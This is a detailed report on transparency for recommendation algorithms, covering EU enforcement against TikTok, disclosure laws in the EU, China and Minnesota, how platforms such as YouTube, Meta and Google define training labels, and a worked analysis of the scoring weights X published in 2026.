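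The Commission objects to TikTok's use of views and likes as a proxy for interest. When someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, TikTok's system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest", according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). That could describe a training label, with a long view recorded as a success, or an input the models use to infer a person's tastes. A company could change one without changing the other, so it would have to disclose which one it had changed.

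The case is also some evidence against the need for disclosure. Investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. Martin recounts that one official told reporters the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". So a regulator can argue that a system causes harm without knowing every weight. But these investigators had internal documents that most outsiders will never see, and proving harm is a different task from checking a remedy. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, not on signals such as viewing time. If TikTok agreed, the Commission would need to know how much each kind of signal counted before and after the change.

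The Commission's KIDS Act, an EU law proposed in September 2026, would raise the same difficulty. It would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Read literally, the rule would allow the invented service to comply by giving its survey a weight of 0.001. At that weight, the survey could favour video B by only 0.0004 points, while finishing and sharing put video A ahead by 0.30 points. To enforce the rule sensibly, a regulator would need the weights and some measure of their effect on the order.

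Other findings in 2026 concerned ranking less directly. In February the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll and other features it considered addictive, a description the company called "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July it reached a similar preliminary view of features on Instagram and Facebook, including personalised recommendation algorithms, autoplay and notifications (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Commission*). These cases rest on the duties to manage risk. Apart from the Shein proceedings, the Commission's recent recommender cases have done little to clarify what Article 27 requires a platform to tell its users.

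### Laws beyond the DSA

Article 5 of the EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation requires online marketplaces and similar services to state the main parameters of their rankings and the reasons for their relative importance. The wording is almost the same as the DSA's, but the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the DSA's rule protects everyone who uses a platform, while the older one protects only business users. Under the older regulation's recitals, main parameters can include specific signals, which helps a platform that wants to list only signals. A platform that lets businesses pay for a better position must also describe how payment affects the ranking. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a simplification of digital law, so it is a poor basis for a new disclosure policy.

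Annex IV of the EU's AI Act comes closest to the wording a disclosure needs. It lists the technical documentation required for high-risk AI systems, including "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its different parameters. It also covers the procedures used to label training data, the metrics used in testing, and the changes made over the system's lifetime. The documentation is mainly for regulators, and the duty does not extend to ordinary social media feeds because they are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Fabbri asks whether leaving recommenders out was a missed opportunity. A platform can still use the annex as a template, because it already covers most of what Article 27 omits.

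China's 2022 rules on algorithmic recommendation directly require providers to publish the purpose of their systems, along with their basic principles and main operating mechanisms. The rules also prohibit models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also file information with the internet regulator, including the type of algorithm and a self-assessment, and update the filing when that information changes. The regulator publishes part of this information in a registry. The duty to state a purpose goes beyond Article 27, but a general statement can satisfy it. For example, the invented service could state its purpose as "to help users find videos they enjoy" at any value of w.

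A 2024 Minnesota statute takes another approach, focusing on evidence from the platforms' own work. It requires social media companies to publish how they assess content quality and use that assessment in ranking. They must also describe product experiments on 1,000 or more users and report the results. These disclosures would help a reader who suspects that a company knows its feed makes people unhappy. But a company could still report experiments without stating which result led it to launch a change. US platforms may also challenge such duties as compelled speech.

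### What proposals add

Article 40 of the DSA now lets regulators obtain, on request, much of the information covered by the 2021 AI Futures proposal. The proposal would also require platforms to provide this information without being asked, so regulators would not have to suspect a problem first.

Loi and colleagues would also require the platform to justify its goal and show that its measurements represent that goal. This requirement best addresses the vague reasons Article 27 seems to allow, because the platform would have to support its claim that finishing a video reflects what viewers want.

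In *Better Feeds*, Moehring and colleagues ask platforms to publish more specific information: the input data and weights in their recommenders and the metrics they use to judge long-term value to users. If the invented service had followed this advice, readers could have seen that w was 0 and that the company judged success by daily visits. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Luca Belli and Marlena Wisniak propose standardized "nutrition labels" that would inform users about recommenders. A standard format would make platforms easier to compare, provided they all measured a signal's importance in the same way.

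The safest course for a company preparing a disclosure is to keep one complete internal record that would satisfy an Article 40 request and base its public explanation on it. The two accounts would then agree, and the company would not have to reconstruct old decisions when a regulator requested information. In the table below, a dash means that the item is not a main requirement of the law or proposal.

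| Law or proposal | Who receives it | Labels | Weights | Goal or reward | Release metrics | Change log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | Users | — | Reasons for relative importance | Only if the reasons reveal it | — | Notice of significant changes to terms |
| DSA, Articles 34, 35 and 42 | Public, with redactions; regulators in full | If relevant to a risk | If relevant to a risk | If relevant to a risk | If relevant to a risk | New report each year |
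| DSA, Articles 40(3), 69 and 72 | Regulators | On request | On request | On request | On request | Documents kept if ordered |
| Platform-to-business regulation, Article 5 | Business users | — | Reasons for relative importance | Only if the reasons reveal it | — | Notice of changes to terms |
| AI Act, Annex IV (high-risk systems only) | Mainly regulators | Labelling procedures | Relevance of parameters | What the system optimises for | Test metrics, not launch criteria | Changes over the system's lifetime |
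| China's 2022 rules | Public and regulator | — | Main mechanisms in words | Purpose in words | — | Updated filing |
| Minnesota's 2024 statute | Public | How the platform assesses quality | Use of that assessment in ranking | — | Results of experiments | — |
| AI Futures (2021) | Public authority | Input data only | May count as a trade secret | Goal function | — | — |
| Loi and colleagues (2020) | Public | How designers measure the goal | — | Goal and its justification | Tests of performance | — |
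| Moehring and colleagues (2025) | Public | Input data only | Yes | Measures of long-term value | Measures of long-term value | — |

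## Document the training labels

A regulator could have the invented service's formula and all its weights and still not know what the feed rewards. The formula's first term is P(finish), and only the training labels define what counts as a finish. The internal record should therefore start with an entry for each label.

### What counts as a finish

Suppose someone watches 18 seconds of a 20-second clip and then four minutes of a 10-minute video. The platform's labeling rule determines whether either view counts as finished.

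| Rule | 20-second clip, watched for 18 seconds | 10-minute video, watched for 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of the length | Finish (90%) | Not a finish (40%) |
| At least 30 seconds | Not a finish | Finish |

The two rules produce opposite labels for both videos. Under the 30-second rule, the clip can count as finished only if the service counts replays, so the entry has to cover replays too. A model trained on labels from the first rule will predict a high P(finish) for short clips, while a model trained on labels from the second will predict values near zero, and each could be perfectly accurate for its own labels.

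Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe several methods that correct for watch time's bias towards long videos by comparing each viewing with viewings of other videos of similar length. If people typically watch 19 seconds of a 20-second clip and two minutes of a 10-minute video, a label based on this comparison would favour the long video for someone who watched slightly less than 19 seconds of the clip and four minutes of the long video. But this label is also flawed, since four minutes may be above the norm only because most 10-minute videos on the service are dull.

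*Formulating Video Watch Success Signals for Recommendations on Short Video Platforms*, by Saket, Velugoti and Mehrotra of the Indian company ShareChat, calls percentage thresholds "naive" and tests other formulas for a successful watch. Competent engineers disagree about the right rule, so a reader can't guess which one a platform uses.

### What the entry must contain

A label entry needs seven items: the event recorded, the threshold and time window, the negative examples, the sampling and weighting of examples, any correction for position on the screen, the source of the label, and the known gaps between the label and the aim.

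The entry should describe the event as the software logs it, because the team's name for the event may mislead. There was such confusion, for example, over lingering on a tweet in Twitter's formula.

The time window can change what a label means. Navboost, a part of Google's search ranking, memorises which results people click for each query. It learns from 13 months of clicks, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) found in the government's antitrust case against Google. Over 13 months, most people who type "nice pictures" presumably want attractive pictures, but on the day of an attack in the French city of Nice, they wanted news. Google handles such cases with a separate system that uses only the last 24 hours of clicks and other interactions. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (Oard, 2023), a set of slides by an expert witness for the plaintiffs, includes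 internal documents describing this system.

Platforms should also define what counts as a negative example. Suppose the invented service shows a video to 100 people, of whom 40 finish it, 20 start it and stop early, and 40 scroll past. If scrolling past counts as a negative, the finishing rate is 40%. If the service leaves out the people who scrolled past, the rate is 67%. The second method favors good videos with dull thumbnails and videos that appeal strongly to only a few people.

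Position matters because people tend to click what they see first. To measure the effect, the service can shuffle the feed for a small share of viewers. Positions in a shuffled feed are random, so if viewers start 10% of the videos in first place and 2% of those in tenth, the difference comes from position. Videos in first place are then started five times as often as those in tenth. If position affects all videos equally, a video that viewers start 3% of the time in tenth place would get about 15% in first place, more than a video that gets 9% there. Without a correction for position, the new model partly learns to repeat the old model's choices. A 2019 paper by Google engineers lists "implicit selection biases in user feedback" among the challenges of ranking videos. Southbridge Research's *Trying to understand this paper* reproduces its abstract.

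The other items depend on where the label comes from. Platforms can get labels from user behaviour, surveys, paid raters or language models, and each source produces different kinds of errors.

### Behaviour: YouTube's watch-time model

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes how YouTube then ranked videos. The system has changed since, but the paper shows how much can depend on how training examples are weighted. Each time YouTube showed someone a video, it recorded a positive example if the person clicked and a negative one if not. In training, negative examples had a weight of 1, and each positive example had a weight equal to the time the person spent watching.

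The model used logistic regression, which predicts the odds of an event (its probability p divided by 1 − p). With YouTube's weights, these odds are close to the expected watch time. The blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* explains why in detail. A shorter explanation follows from the cross-entropy penalty, which is −ln p for a positive example and −ln(1 − p) for a negative one.

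Take N showings that look the same to the model. Suppose k of them led to a click, and let W be the total watch time from those clicks. The weighted penalty is

penalty = −W ln p − (N − k) ln(1 − p)

The penalty is lowest where its derivative is zero, which means W/p = (N − k)/(1 − p). Rearranging gives

odds = p / (1 − p) = W / (N − k)

Now divide the top and bottom by N. W/N is the average watch time per showing, counting zero for showings without a click, and k/N is the click rate, c. So

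odds = (average watch time per showing) / (1 − c)

When the click rate c is small, 1 − c is close to 1, so the odds are close to the expected watch time. For example, if 1,000 showings lead to 20 clicks and each person who clicks watches for 300 seconds, the true average is 6,000/1,000 = 6.00 seconds per showing, and the odds are 6,000/980 = 6.12. When YouTube served videos, it used the odds as the prediction instead of converting them back into a probability.

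The approximation fails when clicks are common. In the blog post's simulated data, the model's estimate matches the true average almost exactly at a click rate of 0.1% (both are 0.0582). At 50%, the estimate is 12.61, about twice the true average of 6.28, as the formula predicts. The error can also change the order of two videos.

| | Video C | Video D |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 2% | 40% |
| Average watch time after a click | 600 seconds | 25 seconds |
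| True watch time per showing | 12.0 seconds | 10.0 seconds |
| Odds the model learns | 12.2 | 16.7 |

People spend more time on video C per showing, but the model ranks D first because D's high click rate inflates its odds. A company could truthfully describe this system as "predicting watch time" even though it gives clickable videos an extra advantage. In apps where the next video plays automatically, almost every showing would count as a click, and the method would stop working. According to the blog post, TikTok-like platforms have adapted the method by choosing a rarer event as the positive example, such as watching beyond a set threshold.

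Sampling can also distort the number. Because most showings don't lead to a click, engineers often discard many of the negative examples. If they kept all 20 clicks in the example above but only 20 of the 980 other showings, the odds would rise from 6.12 to 300. Giving each remaining negative a weight of 49 restores the original figure. Without that correction, the prediction would no longer be in seconds, though the order of videos would stay the same if the service sampled every video's negatives at the same rate. In a formula that adds watch time to other predictions, watch time would then count 49 times as much as its published weight suggests.

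An outsider could find the limits of YouTube's method without its data because Covington and Adams had published how they weighted their examples. Their paper could not show whether watch time was the right aim, and YouTube came to doubt that it was enough. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, reported that the company had introduced two new internal measures of success in two years and was still working out what "quality" meant. According to KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019), YouTube's engineers later that year described a system that predicted engagement and satisfaction separately, including whether a viewer would like a video and how they would rate it.

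### Surveys: Meta's model for Facebook Reels

Survey labels come closer to what people say they value, but there are few of them. Every day, Meta randomly selects some Facebook viewing sessions and asks one question about a video the person has just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta converts the answers into two classes and trains its User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model to predict the class of a viewer's answer.

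Meta's engineering post does not state which answers count as positive, and this can matter a great deal. Suppose two videos get these answers.

| | Video E | Video F |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of 1 or 2 | 10% | 40% |
| Answers of 3 | 60% | 10% |
| Answers of 4 or 5 | 30% | 50% |
| Positive if the cut-off is 4 | 30% | 50% |
| Positive if the cut-off is 3 | 90% | 60% |

A cut-off of 4 favours F, which divides its audience, while a cut-off of 3 favours E, which almost nobody minds. A company can choose between these two kinds of feed with a single line of code.

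Meta weights the answers to correct for sampling and for nonresponse bias, which arises because some people are more likely to answer than others. Suppose the invented service surveys 500 frequent viewers and 500 occasional ones. Fifty frequent viewers answer, and 40 of them say the video was worth their time. Only ten occasional viewers answer, and four say yes. The raw result is 44 out of 60, or 73%. If each frequent viewer who answered is counted as ten people and each occasional viewer as 50, the result falls to 60%. This correction is accurate only to the extent that the ten occasional viewers who answered resemble the 490 who didn't. For example, the ten will not include anyone who closed the app in disgust. Readers therefore need the response rate and the characteristics used for weighting, and Meta's post gives neither.

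The UTIS model is a small layer that takes as inputs the main ranking model's predictions of behaviour and new features describing users and videos. This lets it learn from few survey answers. It also means that, although those answers are its labels, the model mostly estimates people's interests from their predicted behaviour.

Meta compared the model with the rule of thumb it had used before.

| | Old rule | UTIS model |
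|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all classifications that were right) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of predicted matches that were real) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of real matches that it found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

The 48.3% figure is the old rule's precision in identifying videos that people said matched their interests. It does not show how many of Meta's recommendations were a good match, although Social Media Today presented it as the alignment of those recommendations.

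Meta did not publish the share of test cases that were real matches, but readers can calculate it from these figures. Per real match, the UTIS model made 0.339 misses and 0.385 false predictions of a match. Its total error was 28.5% of all cases, so real matches must have made up 0.285/(0.339 + 0.385), or about 39%. The same calculation for the old rule also gives 39%, which suggests that Meta tested both on the same data. Always predicting "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The new model is a real improvement, but the old rule was a weak baseline. Publishing the share of real matches would let readers make this comparison directly.

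Meta also ran a live test with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The ratings show that the model improved what Meta had trained it to improve, and the rise in engagement suggests that this did not make users less active. But a video can match someone's interests without being good for them, and a person caught up in videos about extreme dieting might truthfully answer 5.

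TikTok researchers have used surveys for the opposite purpose, to find videos that people would rather not see. *USM* (2024) explains that recommenders tend to give more weight to positive feedback because negative feedback is scarce. The team put surveys in the feed and trained a model of negative experiences on the answers. A disclosure that mentions only "user surveys" could describe either company's system.

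### Paid raters: Google Search

About 16,000 raters, employed by outside companies, judge search results for Google. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), a short overview of much longer instructions, describes two scales. Page Quality runs from "Lowest" to "Highest" and measures how well a page achieves its purpose. Needs Met runs from "Fails to Meet" to "Fully Meets" and measures how useful a result is for a particular search. Raters must pass a test on the guidelines, and Google instructs them to represent people in their region and set aside their own opinions.

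So a rater's label means something different from a survey answer. In one of Google's examples, someone in Anaheim, California, searches for "batman", and a page about the Turkish city of Batman gets the lowest Needs Met rating because almost nobody there would want it. The label is wrong for the rare person in Anaheim who is planning a trip to Batman, but Google accepts that error by asking raters to judge for typical users.

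The full guidelines are unusually detailed for a public document. They had reached 182 pages by September 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025). Google once kept them confidential, but Search Engine Roundtable says they leaked so often that Google decided to publish them.

Google has been less clear about how it uses the ratings. Its *Search Quality Rater Guidelines update* (2023) says that ratings "don't directly influence ranking". The overview from the same month also says that no single rating directly affects a page's position, but it adds that ratings improve Google's systems by giving them "positive and negative examples of search results", and such examples are training labels.

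The antitrust case produced more detail. In its ruling on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described two ranking models, RankEmbed and its successor RankEmbedBERT, that rely mainly on search logs and scores from human raters. Oard lists six components of Google's ranking that learned from ratings or had settings tuned to them, including RankEmbedBERT and Navboost. The Department of Justice's call notes, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), describe engineers fitting most ranking signals to a combination of page content, user clicks and raters' labels.

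Google's statement can still be literally true, because a low rating does not move the rated page down. But the ratings help train models that score pages no rater has seen, so they do play a part in ranking. A label entry naming the models that learn from each set of ratings would prevent readers from taking "don't directly influence ranking" to mean that ratings play no part. The court documents do not show how much the ratings matter compared with clicks. The court ordered Google to share the clicks and queries behind RankEmbed with qualified competitors, but the plaintiffs had conceded that Google did not have to share the raters' scores.

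Oard's slides also give examples of known gaps that an honest label entry might describe. They quote warnings from internal Google documents that raters may not understand technical queries, cannot accurately judge how popular something is, and often undervalue fresh results. Google's expert testified that the company runs all its rater experiments with mobile versions of the results, so the labels may fit desktop users less well. Oard was working for the plaintiffs and chose documents that helped their case, but Google wrote the warnings itself and could have put them in a label entry with almost no extra work.

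### Labels written by language models

A label can also come from another model. Meta trains some of the systems that gather candidates for Reels using the UTIS model's predictions of viewers' survey answers as labels, so those systems also learn any errors in the predictions. If the label entry read only "survey answers", readers would not know that most of these labels are for videos nobody was asked about.

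A company can give a language model written instructions for producing labels, much as it would instruct a human rater. Epstein and colleagues used a language model to label the values in X posts for their audit, and a platform could use the same method to train a feed. Outsiders may not be able to see the instructions. X, for example, has withheld the prompts for its own classifiers.

Suppose the invented service stops surveying viewers and gives a language model this prompt: "Would a typical viewer find this video worth their time? Answer yes or no." Publishing the prompt would not be enough to explain the labels, because they also depend on how the model interprets "typical viewer" and "worth their time." A newer version of the model might interpret the same prompt differently. The labels would also no longer record what an individual viewer thought of a video, as the survey did, because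 the model gives each video the same label for everyone.

A more specific prompt would state more of the definition. For example, the service could ask for "yes" if the video delivers what its title promises and does not repeat itself to fill time. People could then debate those criteria and check individual labels against them. The labels would still depend on what the language model receives. If the service sends only a transcript, a beautiful film with no speech may be labelled "no". If the model is fine-tuned, part of the definition is in the fine-tuning data instead of the prompt. Epstein and colleagues fine-tuned their model on human judgements, so anyone who wanted to know what it labelled as an expression of a value would need those judgements too.

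The entry for such a label should therefore give the prompt, the exact model version, the material the model receives, and any human examples used to tune it. It should also report how well the labels agree with human judgements, using more than a single percentage. Suppose 100 of 2,000 videos are clickbait, and the language model correctly flags 90 of them but wrongly flags 95 of the other 1,900. Its labels match human judgements on 94.75% of the videos, yet more than half of the videos it flags are not clickbait. Readers could see this problem from precision and recall, which Meta reported for its survey model.

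To catch changes over time, the service could keep a fixed set of videos that people have judged and relabel them after every change to the prompt or model. If an update changes 8% of the labels, it has also changed the definition of value, even if nobody intended that.

### A sample entry

The table gives entries for two of the invented service's labels. The service has kept the survey after all, and its rule for finishing is a compromise that counts both viewings from the first example.

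| Item | "Finish" | "Worth my time" |
|---|---|---|
| Event recorded | Playing time in one sitting, without replays | Answer to "Was this video worth your time?", shown when the video ends or the viewer leaves it |
| Threshold and time window | 80% of the length or 3 minutes, whichever comes first; data from the last 30 days | "Yes" is positive; data from the last 180 days |
| Negative examples | Videos that viewers started but stopped before the threshold; excludes videos they never started | "No" answers; excludes unanswered surveys |
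| Sampling and weighting | All positives and 1 in 10 negatives, with each negative counted ten times; 44% positive before sampling | Random 1 in 2,000 viewings; 4% response rate; weights correct for age group and how often people visit; 58% positive after weighting |
| Correction for position | None, because the label covers only videos that viewers started | None; surveys follow viewings from every position at the same rate |
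| Source of the label | Playback software | Viewers who choose to answer |
| Known gaps | Counts 3 minutes of a one-hour lecture as a finish; cannot detect that a viewer has left the room | Misses regret that comes later; people who leave the app annoyed rarely answer |

The entry also shows that "finish" is a poor name for the first label, because three minutes of viewing counts as finishing any video longer than 3 minutes 45 seconds. The public explanation should read "watched most of the video, or at least three minutes of it".

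The service should date each entry and keep the old versions. If it later replaced the compromise rule with a plain 80% threshold, P(finish) would fall for most long videos, and those videos would rank lower in the feed even though no weight in the formula had changed.

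## Publish the scoring formula and its weights

The label entries define each prediction but don't show how much it counts, so the record also needs the formula that turns the predictions into a score. The invented service could print its formula on one line, but real platforms rarely publish theirs. X has disclosed the most, in releases that began in 2023. Its latest figures are the best public example of a scoring formula, and people misread them on the day they came out.

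### From placeholders to numbers

The code Twitter released in March 2023 named the weights but didn't give their values. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* explains that each weight was an adjustable setting with a default of 0, and that the real values were in a separate machine learning repository. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets, but the list that later circulated puts it at 13.5. Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, noted that Twitter had already changed the file once since the release, which may explain the difference. CSMaP may also have mixed up retweets and likes, since a reply is worth 27 likes on the later list. A dated table with the old values kept beside the new ones would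 have shown which explanation was right.

Social Media Today reported that Musk promised to keep the 2023 code up to date, but X did not. Researchers who later studied the feed had to cite old weights or none.

In January 2026 X published the code of a new system, built around a model derived from Grok. The scoring code, which skills.sh's *x algo scoring* quotes, multiplied each prediction by a named weight such as REPORT_WEIGHT and added up the results, but X again left out the values of the weights. When X published them in August, the weight on visits to the author's profile was 0. A reader who had seen only the formula, which included a term for those visits, might have concluded that they helped a post.

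Researchers told Engadget that the January release, which Musk called a victory for transparency, did not offer transparency that would help anyone understand how X works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The German media research institute Leibniz-HBI also doubted that publishing part of the code would bring clarity. Its *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out that Grok's role in choosing posts for the feed was unclear.

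On 15 May 2026, X added a pipeline that outsiders could run, according to a copy of its documentation, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). It came with a small trained model of about 3 gigabytes, which *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026) calls a "toy", but X did not release the full-size model's weights. The word "weights" can mean either the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns from data or the few numbers that people set in a scoring formula. The May release included the small model's learned weights, but X did not publish the settings of its scoring formula until August, according to *X published the real rules of reach* by the marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026). A platform that says it has "released the weights" should state which kind it means.

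X published its scoring weights on 13 August 2026. A month earlier, Musk had promised to publish all of X's code and invite outside reviewers, as TechNews reported in *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The August release made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Three accounts of the repository give the same values where they overlap, apart from rounding: Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, on a Russian security news site; Foreground Digital; and Social Media Today, which relays a Business Insider reporter's reading. The table compares these values with the 2023 values listed by the software company Tweet Hunter.

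| Predicted behaviour | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 | Not listed |
| Quote the post | Not listed | 5 |
| Send it by direct message | Not listed | 5 |
| Copy the link to share it | Not listed | 20 |
| Follow the author | Not listed | 4 |
| Open the conversation and stay at least two minutes | 10 | Not listed |
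| Each second spent viewing the post | Not listed | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (one term with mute and block) | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | Included above | −58.8 |
| Block the author | Included above | −31.2 |
| Report the post | −369 | −234 |

The August release therefore addressed the most basic complaint about the January release. Readers could see which behaviours counted, and according to Antipov they also got the code that trains and runs the production model. They did not get the production model's learned weights, so they could not calculate the score of a real post for a real user. X also did not publish how often it expects each behaviour or why it chose each value.

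Even so, the values let people check some claims. According to 404 Media, Bier, the former head of product, wrote that X's algorithm had once favoured replies but that "This is no longer true". The August table only partly supports him. The weight of a predicted reply had fallen from 27 times that of a predicted like to ten times, a large cut that still leaves replies well ahead.

### The claim that one report cancels 468 likes

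Dividing 234 by 0.5 gives 468, and many people wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. On the day of the release, Malk wrote in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that "One report can destroy your entire post". Social Media Today described the weights as points "per action". *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* had made the same mistake after the 2023 release, equating one reply that the author engages with to 150 likes.

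As in the invented service, each weight multiplies a predicted probability, here the chance that one particular viewer will like or report the post, rather than a count of likes or reports. Antipov recounts that X's developers explained this in a comment they added to the code on 14 August. They wrote that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so the report term needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

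Some invented probabilities make the difference clear.

| | Like | Reply | Copied link | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 5 | 20 | −234 |
| Contribution to the score | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.010 | −0.0117 |

The four terms add up to 0.0433. The report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. Copying a link has 40 times the weight of a like but contributes less than half as much because it is much rarer.

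The number 468 is an exchange rate between predicted probabilities. If the predicted probability of a report rose from 0.00005 to 0.00015, the score would fall by 0.0234. To offset that, the predicted probability of a like would have to rise by 0.0468, from 5% to almost 10%. Both probabilities are predictions about one viewer's behaviour, so the score can change without anyone having liked or reported anything.

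A real report affects ranking indirectly. It can become a training example, and the model may then predict more reports from people who behave like the person who made it. Antipov writes that, according to X's comments, a negative reaction counts for ranking only if the person came across the post in the home feed. A group that shares a link to a post and reports it in bulk should therefore have little effect on its ranking. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author went through the repository with AI, warns that coordinated reports could still influence training, moderation or other systems outside the formula.

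Even people who know better can easily misread the weights this way. Foreground Digital correctly explains that the system predicts behaviour instead of counting it, but says a few paragraphs later that a single report "outweighs a big pile of likes". X had to correct the same error a day after its release. A platform can prevent much of this confusion by publishing the probabilities next to the weights from the start.

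### What to print beside each weight

Foreground Digital also cites a code comment that the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens, so a reader cannot separate the two from the weight alone. Social Media Today found it interesting that muting an author has a larger penalty than blocking one. X may consider a mute the worse sign, or it may predict mutes less often than blocks and have raised the weight to compensate. A reader who also had the typical probability of each action could multiply it by the weight and compare how much each action contributes to the score.

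Units can mislead in the same way. The weight on viewing time is only 0.004, but it applies to every predicted second. If the model's output is in plain seconds, a post that X expects someone to view for ten seconds gains 0.040, more than the like term adds in the example above. Narayanan warned in 2023 that rewarding pauses amplifies "trashy content" that people cannot help looking at. Anyone who shares that worry has reason to examine this weight, even though it is the smallest nonzero one X published. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that the model may rescale its predictions, which would change the term's real contribution. Publishing the term's typical size would resolve this uncertainty too.

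Average contributions are still not enough, because a term affects the order only if it differs between posts. Suppose a viewer is equally likely to like every post in the running. The like term would then add the same amount to each score and change nothing. What matters is each term's share of the variation in scores among posts competing for the same feed:

share of a term = Cov(term, score) / Var(score)

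Var(score) is the variance of the scores, which measures how widely they differ. Cov(term, score) is the covariance, which measures how much the term and the score rise and fall together. The terms' shares add up to 100%. If the terms are uncorrelated, each term's share is its own variance divided by Var(score).

The next table adds an invented standard deviation (SD) for each prediction and treats the terms as unrelated.

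| | Like | Reply | Copied link | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.010 | −0.0117 |
| SD of the predicted probability | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| SD of the contribution | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0234 |
| Share of score variation | 8.7% | 34.9% | 8.7% | 47.7% |

Likes add the most to an average post's score but account for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Reports have little effect on an average post's score but account for almost half of the variation, because most posts have almost no chance of being reported and a few have a high one. At ten times the typical probability, the report term is −0.117, which outweighs the 0.055 that the other three terms add. So readers who see only X's correction could make the opposite mistake and conclude that reports hardly matter.

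None of these figures identifies a user, and a platform can calculate them from its ordinary ranking logs. X has published one such comparison, stating that reports are over a thousand times less likely than likes. Readers can use this to calculate that, on average, the report term subtracts less than 47% of what the like term adds.

### Weights that depend on the post

A single weight for each behaviour may not fully describe the formula either. In X's August code, the reply weight is normally 5, but it rises to 20 for an original post by someone the viewer follows and who follows the viewer back. The weight multiplies the predicted probability of a reply, so *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes the boost as a way to promote conversation rather than a general preference for friends. A friend's post with a reply probability of 0.004 gains 0.060 from the boost, which would more than double the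 score of 0.0433 in the example. With a reply probability of 0.0004, it would gain only 0.006.

Bier had described a fifteenfold boost to the reply prediction for friends' posts. If he meant this change, the boost was fourfold, because the code adds 15 points to the weight. Anyone trying to reproduce the feed needs the correct figure, and one line of arithmetic in a published entry would have made it clear.

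The reply weight may also fall to zero for some posts. According to Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, X attaches visibility tags to posts that push people to reply, share or click, and in late November or early December it began looking up those tags when building the feed. Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude, quotes X's description of the tag for replies: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." The final switch that would activate this rule is missing from the public code, though Mick thinks it is probably on. Readers therefore know that the weight on a reply could be 0, 5 or 20, depending on the post, but can't be sure that X uses 0.

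### Changes after the sum

People still set many numbers in X's system by hand, and several of these numbers change the score after X has added up the weighted predictions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces five such changes in the August code. X had said in its May documentation, quoted in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system.

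The first step deals with posts whose predicted negative reactions outweigh the positive ones. X squeezes their scores into a narrow band just above zero, which keeps their order but ranks them below all other posts. This also keeps the later steps working as intended, because a discount would raise a negative score. Multiplying −0.04 by 0.75, for example, gives −0.03.

Next, X boosts new authors. In August, it could lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to about 15th or 16th place in the feed. Antipov adds that the post had to be less than 24 hours old and that some settings varied between experimental groups. By early December, Mick reports, the limit on followers was 50,000 and X showed such posts only to people who read the language they were written in. A table of weights would not include these rules, although they determine whether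 some authors reach strangers at all.

The third step stops one author from filling the feed. X published two numbers for it, a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25. Antipov's description, a multiplier that decays by 0.5 but never drops below 0.25, could easily mean that X halves the score for each further post until it reaches a quarter. But the percentages in *A Like Is Worth 0.5* fit a different formula:

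multiplier for an author's nth post = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^(n − 1)

| Post by the same author | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving down to a floor | 100% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| The formula above | 100% | 62.5% | 43.75% | 34.4% |

The two rules use the same parameters, but the third post keeps almost twice as much of its score under the second rule. A disclosure that listed only "decay 0.5, floor 0.25" would be accurate, but readers couldn't calculate the result from it.

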